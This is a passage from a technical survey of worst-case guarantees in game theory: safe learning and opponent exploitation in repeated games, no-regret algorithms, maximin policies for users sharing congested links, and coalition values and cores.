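| Targeted optimality | Anyone in the target class | At least $V_{BR} - \varepsilon$ |
| Auto-compatibility | A copy of the agent | Pareto-efficient, to within $\varepsilon$ |
| Safety | Anyone at all | At least $SV - \varepsilon$ |

Here $V_{BR}$ is what the best response to that partner would earn, and $SV$ is the agent's security level, or maximin value. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. All three requirements must hold with probability at least $1 - \delta$ after an initial period of experimentation. The designer chooses $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and smaller values require a longer period.

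Targeted optimality covers only a chosen class of partners because no agent can learn to predict an arbitrary partner. If the partner's next action can depend on the whole history in any way, its past behaviour does not help predict its future behaviour.

The agent gets a period of experimentation because some early mistakes are irreversible. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. A player scores more in any single round by defecting, but both score more if both cooperate (3 each) than if both defect (1 each). Suppose one possible partner cooperates until the agent first defects, then defects for ever, and another cooperates until the agent first cooperates, then defects for ever. Whatever the agent does in the first round, one of these partners would defect from then on. Powers and colleagues therefore require only the best result still achievable after the experimentation.

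The safety requirement allows an agent to lose a lot in total, as long as its average loss per round is small. With payoffs between 0 and 1, an agent loses at most $\tau$ by experimenting for $\tau$ rounds, and the proof allows a further $2\tau/\varepsilon$ rounds for the average loss to fall to $\varepsilon/2$ per round. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 200 times the length of the experiment. The shortfall can also be permanent. An agent that earns 0.01 less than its security level in every round still meets the requirement, though after 100,000 rounds it is 1,000 units behind.

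Safety also has a strategic disadvantage. In the game of chicken, each player dares or yields, and both do worst if both dare. A partner who knows that the agent will always protect its security level can dare in every round, forcing the agent to yield. Powers and colleagues conclude that in repeated chicken, two algorithms that both meet the safety requirement can never be best responses to each other.

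### Teaching, signalling and falling back

The two-player algorithm TPCM(A) targets partners whose choices depend only on the last $k$ rounds. For example, tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's last move, so $k = 1$.

The agent begins by teaching the partner to play a particular outcome, one that is good for the agent and gives the partner more than the partner's security level. The agent plays its part of that outcome, and whenever the partner does something else, it holds the partner's payoff down to that security level until the partner returns. Teaching can help the agent because the partner may be learning too. In one example, the action Down gives the agent a higher payoff than Up whatever the partner does, but the agent gets only 2 if the partner learns to respond to Down, compared with 3 if the partner learns to respond to Up.

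The agent next sends a signal by playing one action for a fixed number of rounds, then a different action for the same number. A copy of the algorithm does the same, so the two can recognise each other. The agent also checks whether the partner has responded consistently to each recent history. If so, it treats the partner as a member of the target class and computes a best response from its counts of what the partner did after each history of length $k$.

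If the partner appears to be a copy of the agent, each looks for a repeating cycle of joint actions that maximizes total payoff while giving both players at least their security levels. Several cycles may qualify, so the copies switch between them at random until they settle on the same one. The agent then monitors its payoff and stops treating the partner as a copy if the payoff drops more than $\varepsilon$ below what the cycle should give.

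When the partner is neither a copy of the agent nor in the target class, the agent returns to teaching if that worked at the start, and otherwise plays a best response to the partner's recent behaviour. If its average payoff falls below the security level, it switches to its maximin policy. This last rule provides the safety guarantee, and the agent uses the earlier phases to try to do better.

The length of the experiment grows exponentially with $k$, because there are many possible histories and a partner might do something useful to the agent after only one of them. In their tests, Powers and colleagues mostly used $k = 1$. Setting $k = 2$ helped slightly but took much longer to train.

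### The tournament tests

The tests used GAMUT, which generates random games from 34 families. Each match lasted 200,000 rounds, and only the last 20,000 counted. The opponents included several well-known learning algorithms, fixed random policies and the maximin policy. In two-player games, TPCM(A) outperformed the other algorithms in nearly every family.

A simpler version, PCM(S), has no teaching phase and targets partners that choose their actions with the same probabilities in every round. The table gives average payoffs when every player in a game used the same algorithm.

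| Algorithm | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCM(S) | 0.496 | 0.675 | 0.559 |
| Q-learning | 0.400 | 0.550 | 0.340 |
| GIGA-WoLF | 0.374 | 0.411 | 0.255 |
| Smooth fictitious play | 0.118 | 0.254 | 0.027 |
| Maximin policy | 0.103 | 0.111 | 0.023 |

The maximin policy came last at every table size because it never searches for an outcome that suits everyone. PCM(S), GIGA-WoLF, smooth fictitious play and the maximin policy all secure roughly the same long-run average against the worst opponent. Ranking them by that guarantee would tie them, even though their results with copies of themselves differ by a factor of almost five. In long repeated games, the guarantee is therefore more useful as a minimum requirement than as a way to rank algorithms.

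PCM(S) did less well when it played alone against two opponents that used the same algorithm, because it often had to fall back on its maximin policy. Powers and colleagues replaced that fallback with a learning algorithm that has the same guarantee, which improved performance moderately and rarely lowered it.

The scores leave out the first 180,000 rounds, so they don't reflect most of the payoff lost while learning. Shorter matches give some idea of how much the long training matters. In four-player games against all opponents, PCM(S) averaged 0.259 over the last tenth of a 5,000-round match and 0.272 over the last tenth of a 200,000-round match. GIGA-WoLF's average rose from 0.223 to 0.230.

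### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A stricter approach allows no expected loss. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) studies agents that depart from equilibrium in a repeated zero-sum game while still securing at least the value of the game per round on average. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023), Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that this was impossible.

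An agent may risk what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes. An opponent's policy is a gift if it fails to be a best response to at least one of the agent's equilibrium policies. When the agent plays that equilibrium policy against the gift, it gets more than the value of the game. The agent keeps a running total of these excess gains and may later play a policy whose worst-case payoff falls below the value of the game by no more than that total.

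In rock-paper-scissors, the total of gifts stays at zero. The agent's only equilibrium policy plays each move with equal probability, and every opponent policy averages 0 against it. So no opponent policy is a gift, not even always playing rock, and an agent that shifts towards paper has no accumulated gifts to offset a loss to scissors.

Lucky wins don't count towards the total. Suppose the agent plays the even mix in round one, then plays paper in round two if it won and the even mix again if it didn't. An opponent who knows this plays scissors after losing. The agent wins round one a third of the time and then always loses a unit in round two. Its other results average zero, so it loses a third of a unit on average over the two rounds.

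Now suppose the opponent, but not the agent, can also forfeit a round and pay 1. The even mix is still the agent's only equilibrium policy, and the value is still 0, but forfeiting is a gift. Play might go like this:

| Round | Total before | Agent | Opponent | Expected gain | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Even mix | Rock | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | Even mix | Forfeits | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | Paper | Rock | 1 | 2 |
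| 4 | 2 | Paper | Scissors | −1 | 1 |

A single forfeit is enough for the agent to start playing paper outright. Had the opponent switched to scissors in round 3, the agent would have been back at zero, its guaranteed minimum. If the opponent keeps playing rock, the agent wins every round from then on.

As Jeary and Turrini describe it, one of Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms plays an equilibrium policy until its total gains cover the worst-case loss from a full best response, and then switches to that response. An earlier method, by McCracken and Bowling, also lets the agent risk a small extra amount in each round, whether or not it has gained anything, for instance $\beta/t$ in round $t$. With $\beta = 1$, these allowances total about 7.5 units over 1,000 rounds. They let the agent exploit an opponent even in rock-paper-scissors, but its average payoff per round is guaranteed to reach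 the value of the game only in the limit of infinitely many rounds.

*Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* relaxes the guarantee differently. Its algorithm keeps a set of policies that contains the opponent's actual policy with high probability, and the algorithm's expected payoff exceeds the maximin value with high probability. This also allows exploitation in rock-paper-scissors. The algorithm is presumably vulnerable to an opponent who plays rock only to set a trap, because that opponent's past actions are misleading evidence of what it will do next.

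This is harder in large games, where nobody has an exact equilibrium policy to start from. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting policy. The agent can then exploit its opponent without becoming more exploitable, although a poor starting policy gives a poor guarantee. The model of the opponent may also be wrong, and *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) finds that most earlier methods handle either deceptive opponents or modelling errors, but not both. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, calls the effectiveness of opponent modelling in such games "quite limited" so far.

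### No-regret learning and a loss of at most one unit

A no-regret algorithm gives up the strict guarantee in return for reliable gains. Over $T$ rounds, the gap between its total payoff and what the best fixed policy would have earned against the same opponent actions grows more slowly than $T$, typically in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. An equilibrium policy is a fixed policy, so in a zero-sum game with value 0 the agent loses at most on the order of $\sqrt{T}$. If the opponent always plays rock, the best fixed policy is paper, and the agent's winnings grow in proportion to $T$.

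*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that keeps the gains and reduces the possible loss to a constant. The comparison is for symmetric zero-sum games, which have value 0.

| Method | Largest expected loss over $T$ rounds | Winnings from a fixed, exploitable opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium policy every round | 0 | Possibly nothing |
| No-regret learning | Order $\sqrt{T}$ | Order $T$ |
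| Müller and colleagues' algorithm | 1 | Order $T$ |

One unit is the gap between the best and worst payoffs in a single round. The algorithm mixes the equilibrium policy with a no-regret learner, giving the learner a tiny weight at first. When the equilibrium policy has done much worse than some alternative, the algorithm starts a new phase by doubling the learner's weight and restarting the learner from scratch.

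The doubling keeps the loss small. By the algorithm's own estimates, which are right on average, it falls at most $2^{k-1}$ units behind the equilibrium policy during phase $k$, and it leaves that phase only when it is at least $2^{k-1}$ ahead. On reaching phase $k$ it has therefore gained at least

$$1 + 2 + \dots + 2^{k-2} = 2^{k-1} - 1$$

and in the current phase it can lose at most one unit more than that. Like a safe exploiter, it pays for later risks out of earlier gains. The difference is the one unit it stakes at the start, which lets it exploit an opponent who never makes a gift.

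The second bound limits the shortfall from the best fixed policy to the order of $\sqrt{T}/\delta$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\delta$ is the smallest probability that the equilibrium policy gives to any action. The bound requires $\delta$ to be positive because the agent sees only the payoff of the action it took. To learn about an action the equilibrium policy never uses, the agent would have to risk losses by trying it, and a fixed limit on those losses doesn't allow enough trials. Müller and colleagues cite a proof by Lattimore that the two bounds are incompatible when the safe policy is a single action. If the agent could see what every action would have earned, earlier algorithms would already achieve both bounds.

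Many games have equilibrium policies that never use some actions. In these games, the agent can restrict itself to the actions its equilibrium policy uses. It still loses at most one unit, but it can't exploit weaknesses in its partner that only the excluded actions would exploit.

The gains may also take a long time to come. In a million-round game of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, the algorithm keeps some weight on the even mix for roughly the first 230,000 rounds if it uses the settings from the proof.

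The gains came much sooner in Müller and colleagues' own tests, which used 1,000-round matches of Kuhn poker, a three-card version of the game. One flawed opponent played the equilibrium policy except that it always bet with a jack. The equilibrium policy won nothing from it. Another always bet or called with a king or queen and never with a jack. The equilibrium policy won something from it, but less than it could have. Against both opponents, the new algorithm matched the equilibrium policy at first and then began winning at close to the best possible rate. A standard no-regret learner eventually won just as fast, but only after losing money early on.

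### Partners that respond to the learning algorithm

Regret is calculated as if the partner's actions were fixed, so outside zero-sum games it can miss losses caused by the partner's reactions. Against tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, a no-regret agent ends up defecting, because defecting is the better reply to any given action. It earns 1 per round, while always cooperating would earn 3. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) mentions a worse case from auctions, in which a seller can extract a bidder's entire surplus if the bidder uses certain no-regret algorithms.

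They study partners who know the agent's learning algorithm and plan their whole sequence of actions to maximise their own payoff. The agent doesn't know what that payoff is, but it has a list of possibilities with a probability for each. Both players see each other's mixes after every round. In one of their games, with a small tie-breaking amount set at 0.01, the payoffs are as follows, the agent's first:

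| | Partner R | Partner S |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| B | 7.01, 0 | 2.01, 1 |
| C | 7, 3 | 1, 0 |

The agent's maximin value is about 2.6. If the agent uses a strict form of no-regret learning, which also rules out regret about each of its own actions separately, the partner does best by always playing S. The agent then learns to answer with A and earns 3.

The agent can do better by offering the partner a deal. They play C and R half the time and A and S the other half, which gives the agent 5 and the partner 2 on average. If the partner breaks the pattern, the agent goes back to strict no-regret learning, and the partner gets about 1. C always earns the agent less than B, but it rewards the partner for playing R. The teaching phase in Powers and colleagues' algorithm uses the same principle.

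Arunachaleswaran and colleagues represent a learning algorithm by its "menu", the set of long-run joint action frequencies that a partner can bring about. Each type of partner picks its favourite from the menu. If the agent must be no-regret, a linear program finds the best menu for the agent in polynomial time. Without that condition, they have an efficient method only when the game or the number of types is small, and they prove that even checking whether certain menus are achievable is NP-hard.

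An agent that wants to maximise its payoff with the worst type on the list can get around this difficulty. It starts with the highest conceivable target for its own average payoff. For each type, it finds the outcome that type likes best among those that meet the target, and offers to cooperate in reaching it. It also tries to play so that no type can get more in any other way. If no action will achieve this, the target was too high, and the agent lowers it by $\varepsilon$ and starts again. The target never ends up more than $\varepsilon$ below the best achievable worst-case payoff. The agent doesn't need to compute that payoff, because the partner must either accept the offer or show by its play that the agent can't enforce it.

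This worst case covers only the types on the list. The algorithm limits what those types can gain, so a partner with other aims may steer play towards an outcome that is bad for the agent. A designer who doubts the list can also require the algorithm to be no-regret. The linear program can then maximise the worst payoff over the listed types, while the agent still gets its security level in the long run against any other partner. The extra requirement may lower the payoff the agent can guarantee against the listed types.

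### Securing the safety level in an unknown game

So far the agent has known its own payoffs. *As Safe As It Gets* (Kuminov and Tennenholtz, 2008) drops that assumption for two-player fixed-sum games that move between several states, each with its own payoff table. The agent sees the current state and the payoff it receives but never the opponent's action, while the opponent knows everything. For a single repeated game, Banos and Megiddo had already proved that an agent can reach its safety level under these conditions, though very slowly.

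In the A/B game, A earns 10 or 0 and B earns 4 or 6. An agent that has seen all four payoffs still can't work out its maximin value unless it knows which payoffs result from the same opponent action. If the opponent action that gives 10 against A gives 4 against B, the maximin value is 5. If that action gives 6 against B instead, the maximin value is only 4, and the agent should always play B.

Kuminov and Tennenholtz's algorithm uses frequencies to work out which payoffs come from the same opponent action. Now and then the agent tries a random action and records the payoff. If the opponent uses one of its actions 70% of the time, A earns 10 in about 70% of its trials and B earns 4 in about 70% of its trials, so the 10 and the 4 come from the same opponent action. If the opponent uses both actions equally often, the agent can't tell them apart and treats them as one action with the average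 payoff. This does no harm in this game, because A and B both average 5 against an even mix, whichever way the payoffs pair up. An opponent can hide the structure of the game only by playing so that the agent can still earn its safety level.

The algorithm assumes that every payoff it hasn't yet seen has the highest possible value. It computes a maximin policy for this optimistic model, plays it for $T$ rounds and updates the model. Kuminov and Tennenholtz prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the average payoff reaches at least $1 - \varepsilon$ times the best that any such $T$-round policy can guarantee. The number of rounds needed is polynomial in the size of the game, $T$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$.

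The proof requires that, for each of the agent's actions, different opponent actions give different payoffs. The agent must also know in advance the number of states and actions and the maximum payoff. Finally, the agent must have a reset action, which returns play to the starting state but earns nothing that round. Without a reset, trying an unfamiliar action might leave the agent permanently in a worse part of the game, and no learning algorithm could then guarantee the safety level.

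## Users sharing network links: what one agent or a coalition can secure

In poker, an equilibrium policy is also a safe one, but this isn't true when interests only partly conflict. Two users who send traffic over the same links slow each other down, but neither gains from the other's delay. An equilibrium policy is then a good reply to partners who play the same equilibrium, but it may do badly with anyone else. A maximin policy keeps its guarantee with any partner, though the guarantee may be lower than what equilibrium play would have achieved.

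An agent can sometimes secure a worst-case guarantee without giving up any payoff. *Competitive Safety Analysis* (Tennenholtz, 2002) starts from a game that Robert Aumann published in 1985. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Partner left | Partner right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent up | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| Agent down | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

In the only equilibrium, each side plays each of its two actions half the time and averages 3. But an agent that plays this mix averages 4 if the partner always goes left and only 2 if the partner always goes right. An agent that plays up three quarters of the time averages 3 either way. This safe policy guarantees the full equilibrium payoff, while the equilibrium policy guarantees only two thirds of it.

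In equilibrium, an agent mixes its two actions only if the partner's mix makes them equally good. In this game only one partner mix does that, and a hostile partner would choose the same mix to minimize the agent's payoff. The agent therefore gets the same payoff from an equilibrium partner pursuing its own interests as from a hostile one. By the minimax theorem, the agent can guarantee itself that payoff whatever the partner does. Tennenholtz proves that the equilibrium and guaranteed payoffs are equal in every two-player, two-action game without ties or dominated actions, provided that the agent's maximin policy uses both actions.

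When the maximin policy is a single action, the agent's equilibrium payoff can differ from the payoff it can guarantee. Suppose the agent's first action pays 100 or 40, depending on the partner, and its second pays 60 or 50. The agent can guarantee 50 by always playing the second action. With the partner payoffs in Tennenholtz's example, the only equilibrium pays the agent 52, but its equilibrium policy guarantees only 45.

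Matching the payoff of a mixed equilibrium is also a modest result. In the film example, the wife's maximin value equals her mixed-equilibrium payoff, but she would get more if the couple agreed on either film.

### Two users and two links

Congestion has the same structure. In an example from Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, a fast link is worth 6 to a user who has it alone and a slow link is worth 4. Sharing a link halves its value to each user. One user's payoffs are these:

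| | Other user on fast link | Other user on slow link |
|---|---|---|
| Fast link | 3 | 6 |
| Slow link | 4 | 2 |

Sharing the fast link lowers a user's payoff by 3, and sharing the slow one lowers it by 2. A user who takes the fast link 40% of the time has the same expected loss from sharing whichever link the other user takes, and so averages 3.6 in either case. In the mixed equilibrium, both users take the fast link 80% of the time and also average 3.6, but that policy guarantees a user only 3.2.

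More generally, let the slow link be worth $r$ times the fast one, with $r$ between 1/2 and 1. The safe user takes the fast link with probability $r/(1+r)$, and the equilibrium user takes it with probability $(2-r)/(1+r)$. Both expect $1.5r/(1+r)$ times the fast link's full value.

The game has two other equilibria, with one user on each link. The user on the fast link gets 6 and the user on the slow link gets 4, so both do better than the guaranteed 3.6, which matches only the worst of the three equilibria. If the users could take turns on the fast link over many rounds, each would average 5.

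### A crowd of users

Tennenholtz measures the price of safety for a growing number of users. Let $E_n$ be the lowest payoff the agent gets in any equilibrium with $n$ users, and let $V_n(\pi)$ be the guaranteed value of a policy $\pi$ that stays the same whatever $n$ is. The policy is $C$-competitive if

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{E_n}{V_n(\pi)} \le C$$

A 1-competitive policy gives up nothing in the limit, and a 2-competitive policy secures at least half of the equilibrium payoff.

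Suppose users on the fast link split a total of $X$ equally and users on the slow link split $rX$. In equilibrium the two links pay about the same, which puts roughly $n/(1+r)$ users on the fast link and gives each user about $(1+r)X/n$. Tennenholtz's agent keeps the safe mix from the two-user game. If a share $\beta$ of the other users takes the slow link, the agent earns about

$$\frac{r}{1+r} \cdot \frac{X}{(1-\beta)n} + \frac{1}{1+r} \cdot \frac{rX}{\beta n} = \frac{rX}{(1+r)n}\left(\frac{1}{1-\beta} + \frac{1}{\beta}\right)$$

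The bracket reaches its minimum, 4, when the others split evenly. Dividing the equilibrium payoff by this guarantee gives $(1+r)^2/4r$, which is 9/8 when $r = 1/2$ and falls towards 1 as the links become equally fast. So for any $r$ from 1/2 upwards, the agent secures at least 8/9 of the equilibrium payoff, even if the others don't act rationally.

Tennenholtz extends the result to slower second links. When $r$ is below 1/3, the agent does better by always taking the fast link, and the worst case is then that everyone else takes it too. This gives a factor of at most 4/3 for any two speeds. With more links, the factor is at most the average speed divided by the lowest.

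The agent does better than all of these bounds if it chooses each link with probability proportional to its speed. When $r = 1/2$, it takes the fast link two thirds of the time. The table compares three policies in a large crowd, in units of $X/n$. The equilibrium payoff is 1.5.

| Agent's chance of taking fast link | Others split evenly | Two thirds of others on fast link | All others on fast link | Guaranteed |
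|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (Tennenholtz's mix) | 1.33 | 1.5 | Very high | 1.33 |
| 2/3 | 1.67 | 1.5 | Very high | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

No policy can guarantee more than 1.5, because both links yield exactly 1.5 when the others split between them in equilibrium proportions. The same mix works for any fixed number of links $m$. If the relative speeds add up to $R$, the agent gets at least $XR/(n+m-1)$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, while the equilibrium payoff is at most $XR/n$. The ratio of these bounds tends to 1 as $n$ grows, so a user among many gives up almost none of the equilibrium payoff by playing safe.

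The guarantee is this good because the other users can't crowd every link at once, since anyone who moves to the agent's link leaves more room on another. If the agent uses the speed-proportional mix, users trying to hurt it can do no more harm than users acting selfishly.

Auctions have no such limit. Tennenholtz considers a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each of $n$ bidders has a private value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent's guarantee is its expected payoff, averaged over the other bidders' values, when they use the bidding strategies that are worst for it. With two bidders, an agent with value $v$ bids $v/2$ in equilibrium and expects $v^2/2$. If the rival bids their full value, the same bid wins half as often and earns $v^2/4$. No other bid guarantees more. As the number of bidders grows, the share of the equilibrium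 payoff that the agent can secure falls towards $1/e$, or about 37%.

Even this depends on nobody bidding more than the item is worth to them. If rivals might bid any amount, the agent might never win at a profit, so its guarantee is 0.

In auctions for advertising positions, the guarantee depends on what bidders know about each other. Tennenholtz reports that when all bidders know each other's values, the best factor grows roughly in proportion to the number of bidders, which makes the guarantee nearly useless. When values are private and drawn from a uniform distribution, the factor is $e$ or about 2, depending on how quickly clicks fall from one position to the next.

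### What a coalition can secure

Users who act as a group can often secure more than they could separately. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took this idea up in their 1944 book on game theory. As Kóczy describes it, they used the minimax rule to assign a value to each coalition, meaning a group of players who coordinate their actions. For a coalition $S$, the value is

$$v(S) = \max_{a_S} \min_{b_{-S}} \sum_{i \in S} u_i(a_S, b_{-S})$$

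where $a_S$ is the members' joint plan, $b_{-S}$ is what everyone outside does, and $u_i$ is member $i$'s payoff. The formula treats the outsiders as a single hostile opponent. It also takes the members' loyalty for granted, so a compromised member is a separate problem.

This is an early use of worst-case values to compare arrangements of agents. Each coalition is a configuration in which the members jointly control their own places and every other place is open. The values can't rank coalitions directly, because they are payoffs to different groups of people, but they show which groups would gain by leaving a larger arrangement.

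Suppose all $n$ players together earn $v(N)$ and can pay each other. A division of $v(N)$ is in the core if every coalition receives at least what it could secure alone. If the core is empty, some group can do better by breaking away, however the players divide the total.

Shapley and Shubik (1969), in *On the Core of an Economic System with Externalities*, give a simple game with an empty core. Each player has one bag of garbage and must leave it in somebody's yard. A bag costs the owner of the yard 1. A coalition of $s$ players dumps all its own bags outside, while the outsiders dump theirs on the coalition, so the coalition is worth $-(n-s)$. All $n$ players together have nowhere else to put their garbage and are worth $-n$. With three players, the values are as follows:

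| Coalition size | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | −2 |
| 2 | −1 |
| 3 | −3 |

If each of the three players ends up with −1, any two of them have a total of −2 but can secure a total of −1 by dumping on the third, so they leave. The third player now has two bags and can offer one of the pair a better deal. If the pair had split their loss equally, at −0.5 each, the third player and one of the pair could form a new coalition and take −0.75 and −0.25 respectively, and both would be better off. Someone can always make another offer of this kind.

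Likewise, no stable division exists for any $n$ above 2. A stable division has to leave each group of $n-1$ players with at least −1. There are $n$ such groups, and each player belongs to $n-1$ of them, so adding up the requirements gives $-n(n-1) \ge -n$, which holds only if $n$ is at most 2.

The result depends on the players' ability to pay each other. In *Buck-passing Dumping in a Pure Exchange Game of Bads*, Abe studies a version without payments, in which a coalition leaves only if every member is sure to gain. If all bags are the same size, the arrangement where everyone keeps their own garbage is then stable. If two players left, the third could dump a full bag on one of them, who would be no better off.

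But caution can also keep a bad arrangement stable. Abe shows that it is stable for everyone else to dump on the player with the least garbage. The victim can't be sure of doing better by leaving, because the others may go on dumping in the same yard. More arrangements count as stable when players are more pessimistic, because a coalition with a low guarantee is reluctant to leave. Nakayama considers a variant in which a coalition can pay to keep outsiders' garbage out, which limits its worst-case loss to the cost of protection.

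### Coalitions on congested links

*The Good, The Bad and The Cautious* (Bachrach, Polukarov and Jennings, 2010) applies the same coalition value to users of shared resources. The coalition's members choose their links first, and the outsiders then choose theirs to make the members' total payoff as low as possible. To calculate this total, the paper multiplies the number of members on each link by the payoff per user there, then adds the results across all links.

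In one example, three users choose between two identical links. A link gives a lone user a payoff of 2, but gives each user only 1 if two or three share it. One user can secure 1. Two users can secure 3 in total by taking separate links, because the third user can join only one of the links. All three together can get 4. If they split this equally, each user gets 4/3, so any pair gets 8/3, which is less than the 3 it can secure. Since the users are interchangeable, equal shares would be stable if any division were. No division is therefore stable, which means the core is empty.

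Without payments, this game does have a stable outcome, in which two users share one link and the third uses the other. If one of the two moves to the third user's link, the one left behind gains 1 and the one who moves gains nothing. If payments let them split that gain, both have a reason to agree to the move.

When users are interchangeable, a coalition's value depends only on its size, so a computer can test whether the core is empty by checking equal shares against each of the $n$ sizes. Finding the values is harder. Bachrach and colleagues give these results:

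| What each user may choose | Value to compute | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One link, with the same options for all | Any coalition | Polynomial time |
| Several links, with the same options for all | All users together | NP-hard |
| Options that differ between users | All users together | NP-hard |
| Options that differ between users | A single user | coNP-hard |

The difficulty comes from both the members' own planning and the outsiders' worst reply. Planning can be hard even without outsiders. Suppose each user picks a route of three links, and a link is worth 1 to a lone user and nothing if users share it. Finding the best total requires determining whether enough routes fit together without overlapping, which is a standard NP-hard problem. A single user with only one option has nothing to plan, but its guarantee still depends on how few outsiders it takes to occupy all the links that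 matter.

The polynomial-time result in the first row rests on a method that fails with three or more links. The method settles the links one at a time: it chooses how many members use a link, lets the outsiders respond there, and goes on to the next. This lets the members see part of the outsiders' reply before they finish their own plan. Take two members, one outsider and three links:

| Link | Payoff per user with 1, 2 or 3 users |
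|---|---|
| A | 10, 5, 0 |
| B | 10, 0, 0 |
| C | 4, 4, 4 |

If the method starts with A, it puts one member there and checks whether the outsider joins. If so, the second member takes B, for a total of 15. If not, the second member takes C, for at least 14. But members who have to commit in advance can secure only 10, by taking A and B, because the outsider can then join B. When there are only a few links, a computer can still get the right answer by trying every way of spreading the members and finding the worst reply to each, because the number of possibilities grows only polynomially with the number of users.

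Bachrach and colleagues also state that a larger coalition is never worth less than a smaller one it contains, but their proof requires nonnegative payoffs. In the three-player garbage game, where payoffs can be negative, the coalition's value falls from −1 to −3 when the last player joins.

### Guaranteeing several players at once

If a coalition's members can't pay each other, its total payoff is a poor guide to what each member gets. *Mastering multi-player games* (Azar, Feige and colleagues, 2012) considers a representative who acts for several players and wants to promise each of them an expected payoff, whatever one independent player does. One of the paper's examples is the lead plaintiff in a class action.

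A representative can promise too much by offering each member what they could win if the other's choice were fixed. Suppose two members play matching pennies while the independent player only watches. Each member shows heads or tails, and the first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Either member can win 1 when the other's choice is fixed, but the representative can't deliver 1 to both because their payoffs always add up to zero.

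Azar and colleagues prove that the representative can always guarantee each member the "product minimax" value, which is the member's minmax value when the other players randomise independently. In the door game this value is 3/4, compared with a security level of 1/2. Suppose all three players in that game get 0 if they all choose the same door and 1 otherwise. One player alone can secure only 1/2, but a representative of two players can secure 1 for both by sending them to different doors.

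Azar and colleagues test a list of promises by letting the independent player also name the member whose payoff will count. The representative receives that member's payoff minus the promised amount. If some policy keeps the expected result at zero or above whichever member the independent player names, the representative can keep every promise by following it. This is a two-player zero-sum game, so a linear program can solve it. Computing the product minimax values is the hard step, but in symmetric games the representative can avoid it by maximising the members' total payoff and then assigning their roles at random.

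These promises hold on average. In another of their games, each player gets 1 for every other player who makes the opposite choice. The representative sends two members to opposite sides and tosses a coin to decide who goes where. On average, each member then beats the independent player by half a point. In any single play, however, one member wins by a full point and the other only ties, so the representative can't promise that both will win.

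The representative can guarantee more when the game is repeated. Suppose the representative and the independent player each give one unit to either of two members in every round. In a single round, the representative can guarantee each member at most 1/2, because the independent player may give to either member and leave the other with only what the representative gives. Over many rounds, the representative can give to the member the independent player passed over in the previous round. The members' totals then stay nearly equal, and each member's average approaches 1.

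### Outsiders who would have to hurt themselves

Critics usually object that von Neumann and Morgenstern's coalition value assumes outsiders are too hostile. Kóczy calls this "excessive pessimism", because the coalition expects outsiders to hurt it even when this goes against their own interests. The objection matters little in the garbage game, where outsiders have to put their bags somewhere and want to keep their own yards clear, but it is more serious on congested links.

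In an example from Bachrach and colleagues, five users share a main link and a side link. The main link gives each of its users 1 if at most four use it and 0 if all five do. The side link always gives each of its users a small amount, say 0.1. If a coalition of three puts all its members on the main link, the two outsiders can join them and leave everyone with 0. To be safe, the coalition keeps one member on the side link and secures 2.1. But an outsider who helps overload the main link gets 0 and could have had 0.1 on the side link. If one outsider takes the main link and the other the side link, the coalition can put all three members on the main link and get 3.

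*A Generalised λ-Core Concept for Normal Form Games* (Chakrabarti, Gilles and Mallozzi, 2024) compares the main ways of defining a coalition's worth. The table gives the worth of the coalition of three under four of these definitions.

| Version | What the outsiders do | Coalition's value |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Do their worst after the coalition commits | 2.1 |
| Beta | Commit first to doing their worst | 2.1 |
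| Gamma | Each respond in their own interest | 3 |
| Delta | Respond together for their joint benefit | 3 |

Alpha, the value used so far, is the coalition's maximin value, and beta is its minmax value. In finite games the two are equal if the coalition and the outsiders can each coordinate their randomising. Even when they differ, both assume that outsiders are willing to hurt themselves to hurt the coalition, so using beta doesn't answer that objection to alpha.

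Gamma does answer it. Chander and Tulkens (1997) introduced gamma in *The core of an economy with multilateral environmental externalities*, for countries negotiating over pollution. If a group of countries leaves an agreement, the others stop cooperating and each does what is best for itself. The departing group loses the benefits of cooperation, but the others don't pollute just to punish it. They show that under this assumption the core of their game is non-empty, and they construct a plan for cutting pollution, with payments between countries, that no group can improve on by leaving.

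The gamma value predicts the coalition's payoff but doesn't guarantee it. When several equilibria are possible, the definition also picks the one that is best for the coalition. On the main link, this hides a risk that exists even when the outsiders aren't spiteful. Once the coalition has committed all three members there, each outsider would like to be the one who joins. If they can't agree on who it should be, each joins with probability 0.9 in their symmetric equilibrium. Both then join 81% of the time, and the coalition averages only 0.57. The cautious plan secures 2.1 whether the outsiders are malicious or just fail to coordinate.

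Less pessimism also makes stable agreements harder to find. When a coalition expects more from leaving, it demands more to stay, so the gamma core lies inside the beta core, which lies inside the alpha core. Chakrabarti and colleagues give a two-player game in which the level of pessimism decides the outcome. The game can describe two users who send amounts of traffic $a_1$ and $a_2$ between 0 and 1. The first user earns $(1 - a_1 - 2a_2)a_1$, and the second earns the same with the roles reversed. Together they can earn at most 1/4, which they do when one user sends 1/2 and the other sends nothing.

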